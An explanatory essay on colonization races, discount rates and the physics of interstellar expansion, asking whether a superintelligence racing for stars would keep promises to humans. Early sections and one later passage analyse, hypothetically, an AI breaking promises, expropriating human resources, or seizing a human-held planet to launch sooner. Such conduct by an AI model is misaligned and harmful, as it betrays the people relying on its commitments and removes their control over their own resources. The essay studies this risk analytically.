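# Burning the cosmic commons: colonization races and the patience of a superintelligence

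## Colonization races, discount rates and promises: the basic ideas

A colonization race is a contest among settlers for unclaimed territory that goes to whoever arrives first. In outer space, that territory includes more than 10²⁰ star systems within view of telescopes, none with a known owner. Economists call a resource that anyone may draw on, such as an ocean fishery, a commons, and the unclaimed matter and energy of the universe form a cosmic commons. The phrase comes from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which the economist Robin Hanson modelled a wave of settlement spreading from star to star. Settlers "burn" the commons when they try to get ahead of one another by launching more or faster probes, which uses up matter and energy that could have served some other purpose.

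Nobody can build such probes today. In *The Great Filter* (1998), an essay on why we see no signs of alien life, Hanson judged that self-reproducing machines weighing less than a kilogram and able to travel between stars seemed possible within a few centuries. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might build them sooner.

### Why a claim on a distant star is hard to enforce

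Hanson pictures space as almost empty, with a few concentrated sources of resources that he calls oases. The standard example is a star with its planets and asteroids. A seed is a self-replicating probe that lands at an oasis, builds a colony from local material and launches more seeds. The frontier, or leading edge, is the outermost region that settlers have reached, and every oasis beyond it is still unsettled.

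On Earth a state can grant title to land where nobody lives, because it can send someone to evict trespassers before they are entrenched. It can't do this across interstellar distances, because neither news nor fleets can travel faster than light. Suppose a government on Earth owns a star 100 light years away, and a squatter launches a seed toward it unnoticed at 90% of light speed. The seed lands after about 111 years, and light from the new colony takes another century to reach Earth, so the government learns of the landing 211 years after the launch. If it immediately sends a fleet at 99% of light speed, the fleet arrives 312 years after the launch. By then the squatters have had two centuries to grow and arm themselves, and they may have long since launched seeds of their own.

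For reasons of this kind, Hanson assumes that the first seed to land at an empty oasis gets it. He doesn't derive this assumption from anything deeper, and he leaves out any differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis against latecomers. An owner could try to post guards at the star in advance, but the guards would have to win the race to get there first. Patrolling whole regions would also take a lot of resources. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson expects this to be true for a civilization that wants to keep some places as nature preserves and has to stop poachers from slipping in across such distances. Acting before anyone leaves is more promising, because a government can watch the launch sites while all the would-be settlers live around one star.

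### The worry about promises

Suppose a superintelligence has promised humans a share of future resources, or promised to leave them what they already hold. It could gain immediately by expropriation, meaning taking those resources for itself. If it places no intrinsic value on keeping promises, it will keep this one only when the later benefits are worth more to it than what it could seize today. A race for the stars might reduce the value of those benefits, because resources that arrive later can only launch later seeds, which may reach oases that others have already taken. Even a superintelligence with unlimited time might then act impatiently. A commenter on *Permanent disempowerment is the baseline*, a LessWrong post, similarly feared that a superintelligence that discounts the future at all might put completing its goals quickly ahead of a slight concern for human survival.

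### Discount rates and the promise-keeping condition

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which an agent marks down later payoffs. If the rate is ρ, a payoff k years away counts today for 1/(1 + ρ)ᵏ of its size. At 5%, a payoff ten years away keeps about 61% of its value, and at 50% it keeps less than 2%. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002) that the economist Paul Samuelson proposed this form in a 1937 article but doubted that real people behave that way. Economists adopted it anyway, largely because it is simple and resembles compound interest.

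Now take an agent that receives a benefit b every year, starting next year, for as long as it keeps a promise. The whole stream is worth

b/(1 + ρ) + b/(1 + ρ)² + b/(1 + ρ)³ + … = b/ρ.

If breaking the promise would bring a one-time gain G and end the benefits for good, the agent does better to keep its word when

G ≤ b/ρ.

*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) applies a condition of this form to informal business agreements that no court can enforce. An employer pays a promised bonus only if refusing would save no more money than the present value of what the employer would lose when the relationship broke down.

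Suppose the benefit is 1 unit a year. The promise is then worth 1/0.05 = 20 units at ρ = 5% and 1/0.5 = 2 units at ρ = 50%. If the agent's character and the deal stay the same, an agent that could grab 10 units by cheating keeps its promise at 5% and breaks it at 50%. The switch comes at 10%, where the promise is worth exactly 10 units.

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson 2025) contains the same condition in a comparison between an AI that taxes human output every year and one that seizes everything at once, after which humans produce less. If S is the amount taken in the year of seizure, T is the yearly tax and s is the smaller amount taken each year after a seizure, then taxing is the better policy when S − T ≤ (T − s)/ρ. This is the same inequality with G = S − T and b = T − s. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to tax, because it has no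 natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. This removes the expectation of death as a cause of impatience, but even an AI that will live forever may be impatient because it can lose a star to a rival.

Patience also doesn't help if b is zero, because b/ρ is then zero at any discount rate. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, by writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this objection on the If Anyone Builds It website. It accepts that keeping promises is worthwhile among partners who expect to deal with each other again, but argues that humans could not punish a superintelligence for cheating, so the superintelligence would have no practical reason to honour a deal. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a related result using a bargaining model. In the model, if the AI does not care about humans, they stay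 as well off as they were before AI only while it depends on what they supply or while they can impose costs that are large relative to what it can produce.

A benefit might instead come from other civilizations. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposes that an AI which expects to meet them could spare its creators to show that it is stable and restrained. This is speculative, and a meeting millions of years away adds little to b/ρ unless ρ is tiny. Both b and ρ still matter, but a race's effect on ρ is relevant only if there is some benefit to discount.

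### Where haste comes from

Frederick and colleagues separate time preference, which is wanting a good thing sooner for its own sake, from time discounting, which covers every reason for caring less about a later payoff. We can set time preference aside here, because an AI might have any amount of it or none, depending on how its makers trained it, and we can't work out how much from facts about stars or probes. The other reasons determine the effective discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which an agent should mark down later payoffs because of its circumstances, even if it has no time preference.

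One such circumstance is the risk of losing the prize. If a payoff has a 5% chance of vanishing each year, an agent that waits ten years for it collects about 60% of the time, so the risk has nearly the same effect as a 5% discount rate. Frederick and colleagues quote the Scottish economist John Rae, who observed in 1834 that people in safe occupations and healthy countries tend to be frugal, whereas "sailors and soldiers are prodigals". A settler risks losing the oasis to a rival who reaches it first.

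Risk does not always make people use a resource faster, though. In *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, Deacon and Bohn (2000) built an index of how secure ownership is in different countries, based on the type of government and on political violence. They found that ownership security had a large effect on the use of forests and petroleum, but that insecurity did not uniformly speed up extraction. An owner who may lose an oil field has less reason to pay for the wells needed to pump the oil. Similarly, a settler who fears a rival has a reason to hurry towards a star, but also a reason to invest less in a star that the rival will probably get.

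The other circumstance is forgone growth. An agent that can grow its resources at a rate of g a year turns one unit today into 1 + g units next year, so it should not wait a year for less. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that AI could raise the growth of electricity from 3% to 15% a year. If an agent could reinvest at those rates, a promise of 1 unit a year forever would be worth about 33 units today at 3% and fewer than 7 at 15%.

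Nachtrieb and Smith's main point is that growth of that kind cannot last. The world uses electricity at a rate of roughly 3.5 trillion watts, and the Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Electricity use would equal the Sun's output in about 1,100 years if it grew by 3% a year, and in about 230 years if it grew by 15%. Further growth would require other stars, which settlers can reach no faster than light. If settlers spread outward at a constant speed, the volume they can reach after t years is proportional to t³. That volume grows at a rate of 3/t a year, which is 0.3% after a thousand years and far less after a million. So the growth an agent forgoes by waiting can make it very hasty for a few centuries, but only slightly hasty after that.

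### The annual cost of delay

To compare races one needs a single measure of how much haste is worth. Let V(t) be the total value that an expander will eventually obtain if it starts at time t. The annual cost of delay is

−V′(t)/V(t),

where V′(t) is the rate at which V changes as the start moves later. The minus sign makes the cost positive when V is falling. Dividing by V turns the loss into a fraction, so a cost of 0.01 per year means that an expander who waits a year gives up about 1% of everything it would otherwise have obtained.

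Hanson uses the same expression for how a seed's value depends on its launch date, and calls it a local discount rate. If an agent uses resources only to launch seeds, resources that arrive a year late launch seeds a year late, so the agent should discount them by exactly this rate. Hanson's colonists also use the rate to decide when to send out seeds. While a colony's resources grow by 10% a year and a year's delay reduces a seed's value by 2%, the colony gains more by growing than by launching. It should start to send seeds in earnest once its growth has slowed to 2%.

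The share of the remaining prize lost by waiting a year can change over time even when the amount lost each year does not. If a prize shrinks by the same amount each year and is gone after 1,000 years, a year's wait loses 0.1% of what is left at the start, 0.2% halfway through, and 1% with a century to go. Between close rivals, the loss can come all at once. If a rival will certainly land on a given day and take everything, waiting loses nothing until the last moment at which one could still arrive first, and after that the whole prize is lost. An average over many years would hide that deadline.

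### Three questions for every race

Some models of colonization races have a single expander with no rivals, others have groups that set out from the same planet, and others have civilizations that start in different galaxies. Three questions apply to all of them.

The annual cost of delay is the value lost by waiting a year. It shows how far an agent's circumstances could raise its effective discount rate.

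In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg asks whether it is rational to use up much of the available resources on expansion, or whether even a very aggressive species would leave a good deal for other uses. He points out that Hanson's settlers make many short hops and face pressure at every generation to use more resources, while a civilization that launches directly at distant targets needs few generations and limited resources. A settler may lose a great deal with each year of delay and still burn little fuel, if burning more would add almost no speed.

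In *The Great Filter*, Hanson expects that colonists in such a race who travel too slowly or linger too long will be outnumbered by others, and that the others will send faster and riskier probes for a chance at being first. Hanson (2008) later framed this in terms of personalities. Some descendants of humanity might strip their surroundings as fast as they can, while others might prefer to disturb them as little as possible. He says that which kind prevails depends on how strongly those descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

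## One expander with no rivals: the cost of a year's delay

An expander with no rivals still loses something by waiting, because the expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach every year. To calculate the loss, we first need to know what the expander could reach if it launched now.

### Launching from one solar system

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that one solar system has enough resources to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Nobody has the technology yet, so they ask what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task.

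The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors in orbit around the Sun. Machines would build it by taking Mercury apart, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. The panels power the mining, the mined material becomes more collectors, and those collectors power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to turn each batch of material into working collectors. Even so, the feedback is strong enough to dismantle Mercury in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

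Each probe carries a seed, which they assume weighs 30 grams. They point out that an acorn weighing about a gram can already build a large structure that makes more acorns. As an upper limit they take 500 tonnes, from a much more cautious design of 1980. Fixed launchers such as magnetic guns would supply the speed, so the probe needs fuel only for braking. That fuel still dominates the design, because the mass a probe needs grows very steeply with the speed it has to lose. Armstrong and Sandberg compare four options:

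| Braking method | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in range | Launch time, 30 g seed | Launch time, 500 t seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

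The launch times assume that the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output, that the launchers lose half the energy they receive, and that nobody uses the energy for anything else. A probe without a rocket would rely on the expansion of space to slow it down, which works best for the most distant galaxies. The totals include spares. A dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe travelling at 99% of light speed, so Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 probes per galaxy at that speed, compared with two at the lower speeds.

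They regard dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the plan. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, probes would struggle to get beyond the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours. The energy budget has a much larger margin. Even the slowest launch in the table takes 11,400 years, a tiny fraction of a journey lasting billions of years.

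### Why the reachable universe shrinks

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and dark energy, an unexplained form of energy that fills space, is speeding up the expansion. In the standard model of cosmology, the distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out what this means for travellers.

On a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance, a light ray leaving Earth now crosses one light year in its first year. It then crosses the map more and more slowly, because space expands and each light year on the map represents a longer real distance. Even if the ray travels forever, it covers only 16.5 billion light years of the map, so nothing that leaves today can reach a galaxy beyond that distance. About 20 billion galaxies lie closer, fewer than 5% of those in the observable universe. Armstrong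 and Sandberg's total is lower mainly because they count only bright galaxies and because their probes lose speed as they coast through expanding space.

A ray that leaves next year misses that first light year, so its limit is one light year closer. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the volume shrinks by three times the fraction that the radius does. The annual cost of delay is therefore

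3 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in five billion, which is Ord's figure. It amounts to about three galaxies a year.

This fraction hardly depends on probe speed. A probe that maintains 50% of light speed gets half as far as light, whether it leaves now or in a billion years, so delay shrinks its range by the same proportion as light's. Ord finds similar proportional losses at any speed above about 2% of light speed.

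The fraction lost by waiting a year hardly depends on the date either. At any later time, it is 3 divided by the distance to the limit in light years, measured at that time rather than on today's map. Ord calculates that this distance will rise only to about 17.3 billion light years. A lone expander therefore has very nearly Samuelson's constant discount rate, and the rate is extremely low. At that rate, a promise of one unit a year forever is worth about 5 billion units, compared with 20 units at a discount rate of 5%.

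An expander that waits a million years loses about 0.02% of the galaxies it could have reached. If it waits 100 million years, it loses about 2%, and if it waits a billion years, about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group is still within reach.

All of this assumes that the density of dark energy stays constant as space expands. Measurements fit that assumption, but Ord notes that they don't exclude the alternatives. If the density grew, the expansion could eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, and an expander might have much less time. If the expansion stopped accelerating, a probe could reach an unlimited number of galaxies.

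### Enormous losses and tiny fractions

Three galaxies a year is thousands of stars every second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier measured the loss from delay in lives, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ stars, that each star could power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

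Bostrom concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed, and that reducing the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years uses up less than 1% of the time available.

The fraction matters because the expander is choosing between pursuing the same prize now and pursuing it a year later. Let p be the probability that the expansion succeeds and V its value if it does. Waiting a year reduces V by a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the wait is worthwhile if it raises p by a larger fraction. V cancels out, so the answer is the same whether V is 20 galaxies or 20 billion, and whether we count it in stars or lives. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects "a grand strategy of haste" for this reason.

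Waiting wastes starlight as well as galaxies, and Bostrom's essay opens with the image of suns lighting empty rooms. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so the lost starlight would hardly matter to an expander that could turn matter into energy more efficiently, for example by dropping it into black holes. An expander that could use only starlight would also lose little, because a star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years and a year's light is about one ten-billionth of the total.

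An expander that loses little from a delay can still be impatient about some things. While the Mercury swarm is growing, a collector working today can help build many more within a few years, so the expander would give up a lot of later energy for a little more now. The forgone-growth effect is strongest at this stage. Yet if the whole swarm is finished a year late, the expander loses only one part in five billion of what it will eventually hold.

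The absolute loss matters when it is weighed against something small and fixed. Suppose an AI could launch a year earlier by seizing a human-held planet. It would gain about three galaxies in exchange for one planet, and if it cared only about its total resources, it would accept the trade however patient it was. The choice then depends on whether the seizure would really save a year. If a swarm built from Mercury can power the whole launch in six hours, an extra planet may save very little time.

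### Waiting for a faster ship

When a year costs so little, a very small improvement in technology can repay it. *Space races* gives a simple test. A ship that leaves now at speed v₁ takes L/v₁ years to cover a distance L. A ship that leaves d years later at a higher speed v₂ arrives d + L/v₂ years from now. The later ship therefore arrives first if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d,

where L is in light years and the speeds are fractions of the speed of light. Over a billion light years, at close to light speed, going faster by one part in a billion saves about a year. At lower speeds the same formula can justify very long waits. A ship travelling at 50% of light speed needs 2 billion years for the trip, and one travelling at 50.5% needs about 1.98 billion, so it would be worth waiting nearly 20 million years for the faster ship.

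A lone expander may care about how far it can reach, not when it arrives. In that case, an even smaller gain in speed makes up for waiting. A year's delay shortens its range by one part in 16.5 billion, so increasing its speed by the same proportion offsets the loss.

Larger gains in speed can be worth waiting billions of years for. Probes that travel at a steady 50% of light speed can settle 12.5% of the volume that light can reach. Ord estimates that a delay of ten billion years would put about 80% of the galaxies out of reach, but probes that then left at a steady 99% of light speed could still settle nearly all of the remaining 20%. So if waiting ten billion years were the only way to get the faster engine, the expander would settle more by waiting than by leaving now at half the speed of light.

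The case for waiting weakens as technology matures, because nothing can go faster than light. Once probes can sustain 99% of light speed, the best possible improvement adds about 3% to the volume they can reach. That would justify a wait of at most about 170 million years, and no wait if engineers have good reason to think they can't improve the design.

An expander can also settle nearby systems while it waits. Sandberg recommends doing this first, even without competition, and using their resources to launch faster probes at distant targets. By his figures, a probe that leaves at 50% of light speed and coasts can get about 4 billion light years away, but one that stops every billion years to regain its speed can get about 7.5 billion, so it can reach more than six times the volume of space. The argument for patience therefore applies mainly to launching the long-range probes, and it assumes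 that nobody else might launch first.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

An expander that has already settled its galaxies might have a reason to leave their resources untouched. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that we see no aliens because old civilizations are aestivating, or sleeping through a warm season. They would have expanded early, secured their matter and then waited for the universe to cool.

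The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat and k is a constant of nature. A computer can avoid most erasures by working in steps that it can reverse, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the heat goes into the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang. That radiation is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. After some 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to a floor of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and a unit of energy will then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. If so, the energy in the Earth's mass could eventually support more computation than burning the entire observable universe now.

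Like Bostrom's lives per second, the factor of 10³⁰ is tiny when expressed as a yearly rate. Spread over 1.4 trillion years, it is a return of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, or one part in 20 billion. An agent with a higher effective discount rate than that should not wait. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilizations to have very low discount rates, because they will have removed most dangers and can pause their minds so that the wait seems instant. But pausing doesn't reduce the risk of losing the stored resources in the meantime. A risk of one in ten billion a year over 1.4 trillion years would more than cancel the gain.

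There is also a problem with the physics. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) accept Landauer's principle but deny that the heat has to go into the background radiation. They argue that the scarce resource is negentropy, the difference between a system's entropy (disorder) and the maximum it could have. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of information, whatever the temperature of the universe.

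Take a hot tank and a cold tank. An engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can power the erasing, and the disorder from the erased bits can go into the cold tank. This continues until the tanks reach the same temperature. If S is their total entropy at the start and S_max is their entropy at the end, the number of bits they can erase is

(S_max − S) / ln 2,

with entropy measured in units of k. The temperature of the background radiation does not appear in this formula, so the owner gains nothing by waiting. The universe today is full of matter that is out of equilibrium in this way, and a civilization can use it now without giving up any later reward.

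A weaker version of the aestivation argument still holds. Once the two tanks are equally warm, they can still drive an engine if the background is colder. If their owner uses up this temperature difference as soon as it appears, a large difference never builds up, and the later cooling yields almost nothing. If the owner instead waits until the background is as cold as it will ever be, the number of bits that can be erased is roughly proportional to 1/T, where T is the background temperature at that point. So a civilization has a reason to wait after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and run that matter down to equilibrium. Bennett and colleagues are unsure whether even this would hold in a more realistic model of the universe.

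According to the reply, an expander could still lose the later reward, but only by dumping waste heat into the background radiation while that radiation is still warm. *Space races* warns that using resources too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰. If Bennett and colleagues are right, that warning applies at most to expanders who vent their heat this way.

Neither side of this dispute gives an expander a reason to delay acquiring matter. The civilizations Sandberg and colleagues describe expand first and sleep afterwards. Bennett and colleagues point out that a civilization with spare matter could build containers to trap some of the background radiation and use it as another cold reservoir. Even matter with no usable energy of its own could form the walls, so the cooling of the universe gives a civilization an extra reason to control as much of it as possible.

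## Hanson's 1998 model of the settlement frontier

A lone expander that waits a year loses about one part in five billion of what it could gain, but the colonists in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* are surrounded by rivals. Hanson asks how they will behave once settlement has spread for so long that only the fastest lineages remain at the front.

Hanson wrote the paper to help the search for alien civilizations. In his view, astronomers had brought careful physics to that search but relied on intuition about how societies behave. Some assumed that life fills every available niche. Others, including Carl Sagan and William Newman, argued that only peaceful civilizations last long enough to settle the galaxy, and so assumed zero population growth. Hanson wanted to derive settlers' behaviour from stated assumptions about technology and competition.

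The paper stayed a working paper. In a mailing-list message titled *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1999) reports that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper. A later book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), restates the argument without equations and spells out several assumptions that the paper leaves implicit.

### What the model assumes

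The model assumes that the first seed to land at an empty oasis gets it, and that oases are all alike and spread evenly through space. Each seed has to commit to one target, and if that target is already taken, the seed is too weak to try another. Everyone has the same technology, which no longer improves. Hanson thinks this is plausible once physicists know the laws of nature well and engineers have explored most of the possible designs.

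The 2008 chapter adds that invading a settled oasis takes more resources than it yields, even for a very patient invader. It also assumes that nobody can build a seed that reliably crosses a million light years in one voyage, so the quickest way to travel far is to stop often and rebuild. This conflicts with Armstrong and Sandberg, whose probes fly directly from the Sun to other galaxies.

The model also assumes that the colonists' values differ, or mutate from time to time, and that colonies are free to act on them. Values must pass fairly reliably from one generation to the next, because a fast lineage will not stay fast if its descendants behave at random. There must be many generations, and any alien waves of settlement must start far enough away to leave time for them. Hanson does not think much initial variety is necessary. One or two colonists who want to win the race above all else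 would be enough if the competition lasted long enough.

A government strong enough to keep every colonist to the same slow habits for a million years could prevent all this. Hanson sees at least a 5% chance that his combined assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He considers that good for a forecast so far ahead.

### Growth from one generation to the next

Hanson's growth equation gives the number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next set of oases:

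G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A(bx)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the distance each seed flies, in light years, and v is its speed as a fraction of light speed. The flight therefore takes x/v years.
- T is the length of a generation in years, from one landing to the next. Taking away the flight time leaves T − x/v, the time the colony spends at its oasis, which Hanson calls s.
- R(s) is the stock of resources the colony has after s years, once it has paid for a launching facility.
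- C is the cost of building and launching one more seed.
- A(bx) is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive a flight of x light years. The factor b reflects how quickly collisions and breakdowns destroy seeds, and it depends on their speed and on how well they are armoured, or "hardness".

A colony can produce R/C seeds, and one in every A survives, so G = R/(CA) seeds arrive. Staying longer at the oasis increases R. Flying farther increases A and also takes time the colony could have spent growing.

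### Why the frontier belongs to the fastest

A lineage that moves x light years every T years advances at an average speed of x/T. It also has to keep up its numbers, because a lineage that delivers fewer than one seed per colony dies out. Hanson's condition for the frontier is therefore

maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1,

where the colonists choose the distance, the length of a generation, and the speed and hardness of their seeds.

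This results from selection. If each colony at the front delivered two seeds to new oases, a mutant lineage could leave a little earlier, or aim a little farther, and still deliver more than one seed per colony. Its descendants would pull ahead and eventually become numerous enough to occupy the oases that the others would otherwise have settled. The original front is therefore unstable, and the process stops only when no lineage can go faster without dying out, which happens when G is exactly 1.

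Hanson's first result is that a colony at the leading edge has, on average, only one seed that survives to settle a new oasis, however many it launches. Hanson compares this to plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds and leave on average one successor. The population at the edge doesn't grow, because the colonists have traded all their spare fertility for speed.

The result is exact only for a flat front. A front that curves outward has more oases ahead of it than behind, so colonists have to go a little slower so that more seeds survive to fill the extra volume. They would also slow down and stock up near the rim of a galaxy, because oases decline faster there than the dangers of the journey.

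### An illustration with numbers

Hanson leaves R and A as general functions, so these figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose resources grow as R = (s/10)³, with s in years, and each seed takes one unit of resources, so C = 1. A colony then needs ten years to gather enough for one seed. Suppose also that seeds fly at half the speed of light, and that the journey destroys them at a constant rate of 0.1 per light year, so A = e^(0.1x).

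With G = 1, the number of seeds launched equals the number needed for one survivor:

(s/10)³ = e^(0.1x), which gives x = 30 ln(s/10).

Each length of stay therefore fixes how far the seeds can go. The resulting speeds are:

| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Length of hop (light years) | Length of a generation (years) | Speed of advance (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.4 | 12 | 39 | 0.309 |
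| 20 | 8 | 21 | 62 | 0.338 |
| 27 | 20 | 30 | 87 | 0.344 |
| 40 | 64 | 42 | 123 | 0.338 |
| 60 | 216 | 54 | 168 | 0.321 |

The best time to stay before launching is about 27 years. A colony then launches about 20 seeds on hops of 30 light years, 19 of them perish, and the frontier advances at 0.34 of light speed. Colonists who leave after 15 years can launch so few seeds that they have to make short hops. Those who stay 60 years can fly much farther, but not far enough to make up for the extra time.

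The highest speeds in the table are close together, but the differences add up. After 10,000 years, a lineage that stays 40 years at each oasis is about 65 light years behind the fastest one, which is more than two hops. By then it is reaching oases that others settled centuries earlier.

The number of seeds lost is also why Hanson expects colonists to devote heavy resources to protecting them. If better armour halved the rate of destruction, A would fall to its square root. Then 4.5 seeds could replace 20, so it would be worth using up to 4.5 times as many resources on each. Protection is worth more when more seeds are lost. In Hanson's example, a trillion plain seeds are worth the same as a million that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far.

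### Frontier selection in toads and beetles

Biologists have observed a similar selection effect in animals. People brought cane toads to north-eastern Australia in 1935 to control insect pests, and the toads have been spreading since. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads. In tropical Australia, the distance a toad travels in a day rose from about 20 metres to about 200 as the invasion moved west. The invasion front sped up from less than 15 kilometres a year to more than 50. Toads in their native range and in Hawaii still move little, and studies of offspring raised in captivity indicate that the tendency to travel is partly inherited.

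Shine and colleagues describe two processes at the front. In each generation, only the toads that travel farthest reach new ground, so they breed mainly with one another. New ground is also uncrowded, which favours toads that reproduce quickly. Hanson's growth equation has the same combination, since growth and distance both add to the colonists' speed.

The toads also show that selection favours long-distance travel only where the environment allows it. Along the east coast, where the nights get colder towards the south, the front still moves less than 10 kilometres a year and the toads have not become long-distance travellers. In Hawaii, patches of dry ground and porous volcanic soil make long journeys risky, and the toads never evolved to make them.

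The Australian invasion has no control showing how it would have spread without selection. *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* (Ochocki and Miller, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment with such a control, in which bean beetles spread along rows of connected dishes of black-eyed peas. In nine invasions, the beetles bred where they ended up. In nine others, the experimenters shuffled the beetles among the dishes after each round of travel, keeping the number in each dish the same, so that fast beetles could not pass on their genes at the front. After ten generations, the undisturbed invasions had spread 8.9% farther on average than the shuffled ones.

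The speed of the undisturbed invasions also varied 41 times as much between rows as the speed of the others, and the two slowest of all 18 were undisturbed. Ochocki and Miller suspect this was because one or two beetles often founded the farthest settlement, so the genes carried forward depended on chance. Hanson's argument is about the long run, but over a few generations a front may inherit the habits of whoever happened to get there first. This might affect self-copying probes less than beetles. Ochocki and Miller discuss an experiment with plants that reproduce without sex, in which evolution made the speed of spread less variable, perhaps because the fastest lineage could take over the front without mixing with others.

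The number of generations of settlers depends on how dangerous space is. In the illustration, a wave crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide takes about 3,300 generations. If flights were a hundred times safer, the hops would be 3,000 light years long and the crossing would take about 33 generations. *Space races* objects that selection would have much less chance to work over so few generations.

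### When colonists leave

In the illustration, the colonists leave while their resources are still growing by 11% a year. When the danger per light year is constant, the length of a hop is proportional to ln R, so the fastest lineage maximizes ln R/s. This ratio is the average growth rate over a stay of s years, counting from one seed's worth of resources at the landing. Another year at the oasis raises the average as long as the current growth rate is above it, so the colonists leave when the current rate has fallen to the average. After 27 years, both rates are 3/27, or 11%.

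Hanson proves that if the danger per light year is constant, colonists at the leading edge launch only after growth has begun to slow. If resources grew at a constant rate, doubling the stay would double the hop, so the length of the stay wouldn't affect speed. If growth were accelerating, staying longer would always be better. Farther back, in a wave that has settled into a steady shape, he finds that the same launch rule holds and that seeds land only where the danger of continuing is rising.

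The model suggests that colonists from our solar system would wait a long time before setting out. Human growth has so far sped up. Hanson estimates that the population doubled every quarter of a million years before farming and every thousand years after it, and that the economy has doubled every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Colonists with the preferences that selection favours would stay at home until growth began to slow.

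A colony would also put nearly everything it can spare into one main launch, when its growth slows as it uses up its best resources.

### Falling behind

Small variations in landing dates and flight speeds push some seeds back from the edge, into regions where others have already settled. Let Q be the chance that a seed finds its target oasis empty. At the leading edge Q is 1, and behind it Q is lower. Hanson then defines U as the value, to colonists, of landing a seed at a given place and time:

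U(now) = the largest possible value of G × Q × U(next landing).

In the model, a landing is valued only for the later landings it leads to. Colonists try to maximize this value by choosing how long to stay, how far to send their seeds and what kind of seeds to build.

In a steady wave, each generation on average ends up farther from the edge than its parents. It is also more numerous, because colonies that no longer have to hold the maximum speed can deliver more seeds. Because of crowding, these colonies wait longer before launching, send out more seeds and try for kinds of oasis that the leaders ignored. They also put more effort into finding out which targets are still free. If the design of the seeds' armour is fixed, each generation's seeds also fly more slowly.

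These colonists are nevertheless in a hurry, because they have inherited the preferences of ancestors at the edge, who valued whatever kept their descendants there. If the main launch has used up the means of growing quickly, those who stay behind want to leave as soon as possible. Hanson also derives a minimum growth rate, below which colonists will skip an oasis. He later adds that laggards would give up a safe, moderate pace and risk going much slower for a chance of going much faster, because a lucky gamble is their best way back to the front.

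A lineage can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of the resources it holds far behind the frontier to colonists who settle down and use what they have. This possibility weakens the case that the race leaves nothing of value.

### Ash and slow-burning trunks

Hanson compares the passing wave to a wildfire that burns kindling to ash and leaves thick, slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The kindling is whatever lets a newly landed seed grow quickly into a launch site. For example, Hanson says that if seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, the wave might leave systems with many asteroids and few comets. Most other resources don't help colonists get ahead, and colonists who stay to exploit them fall behind the front.

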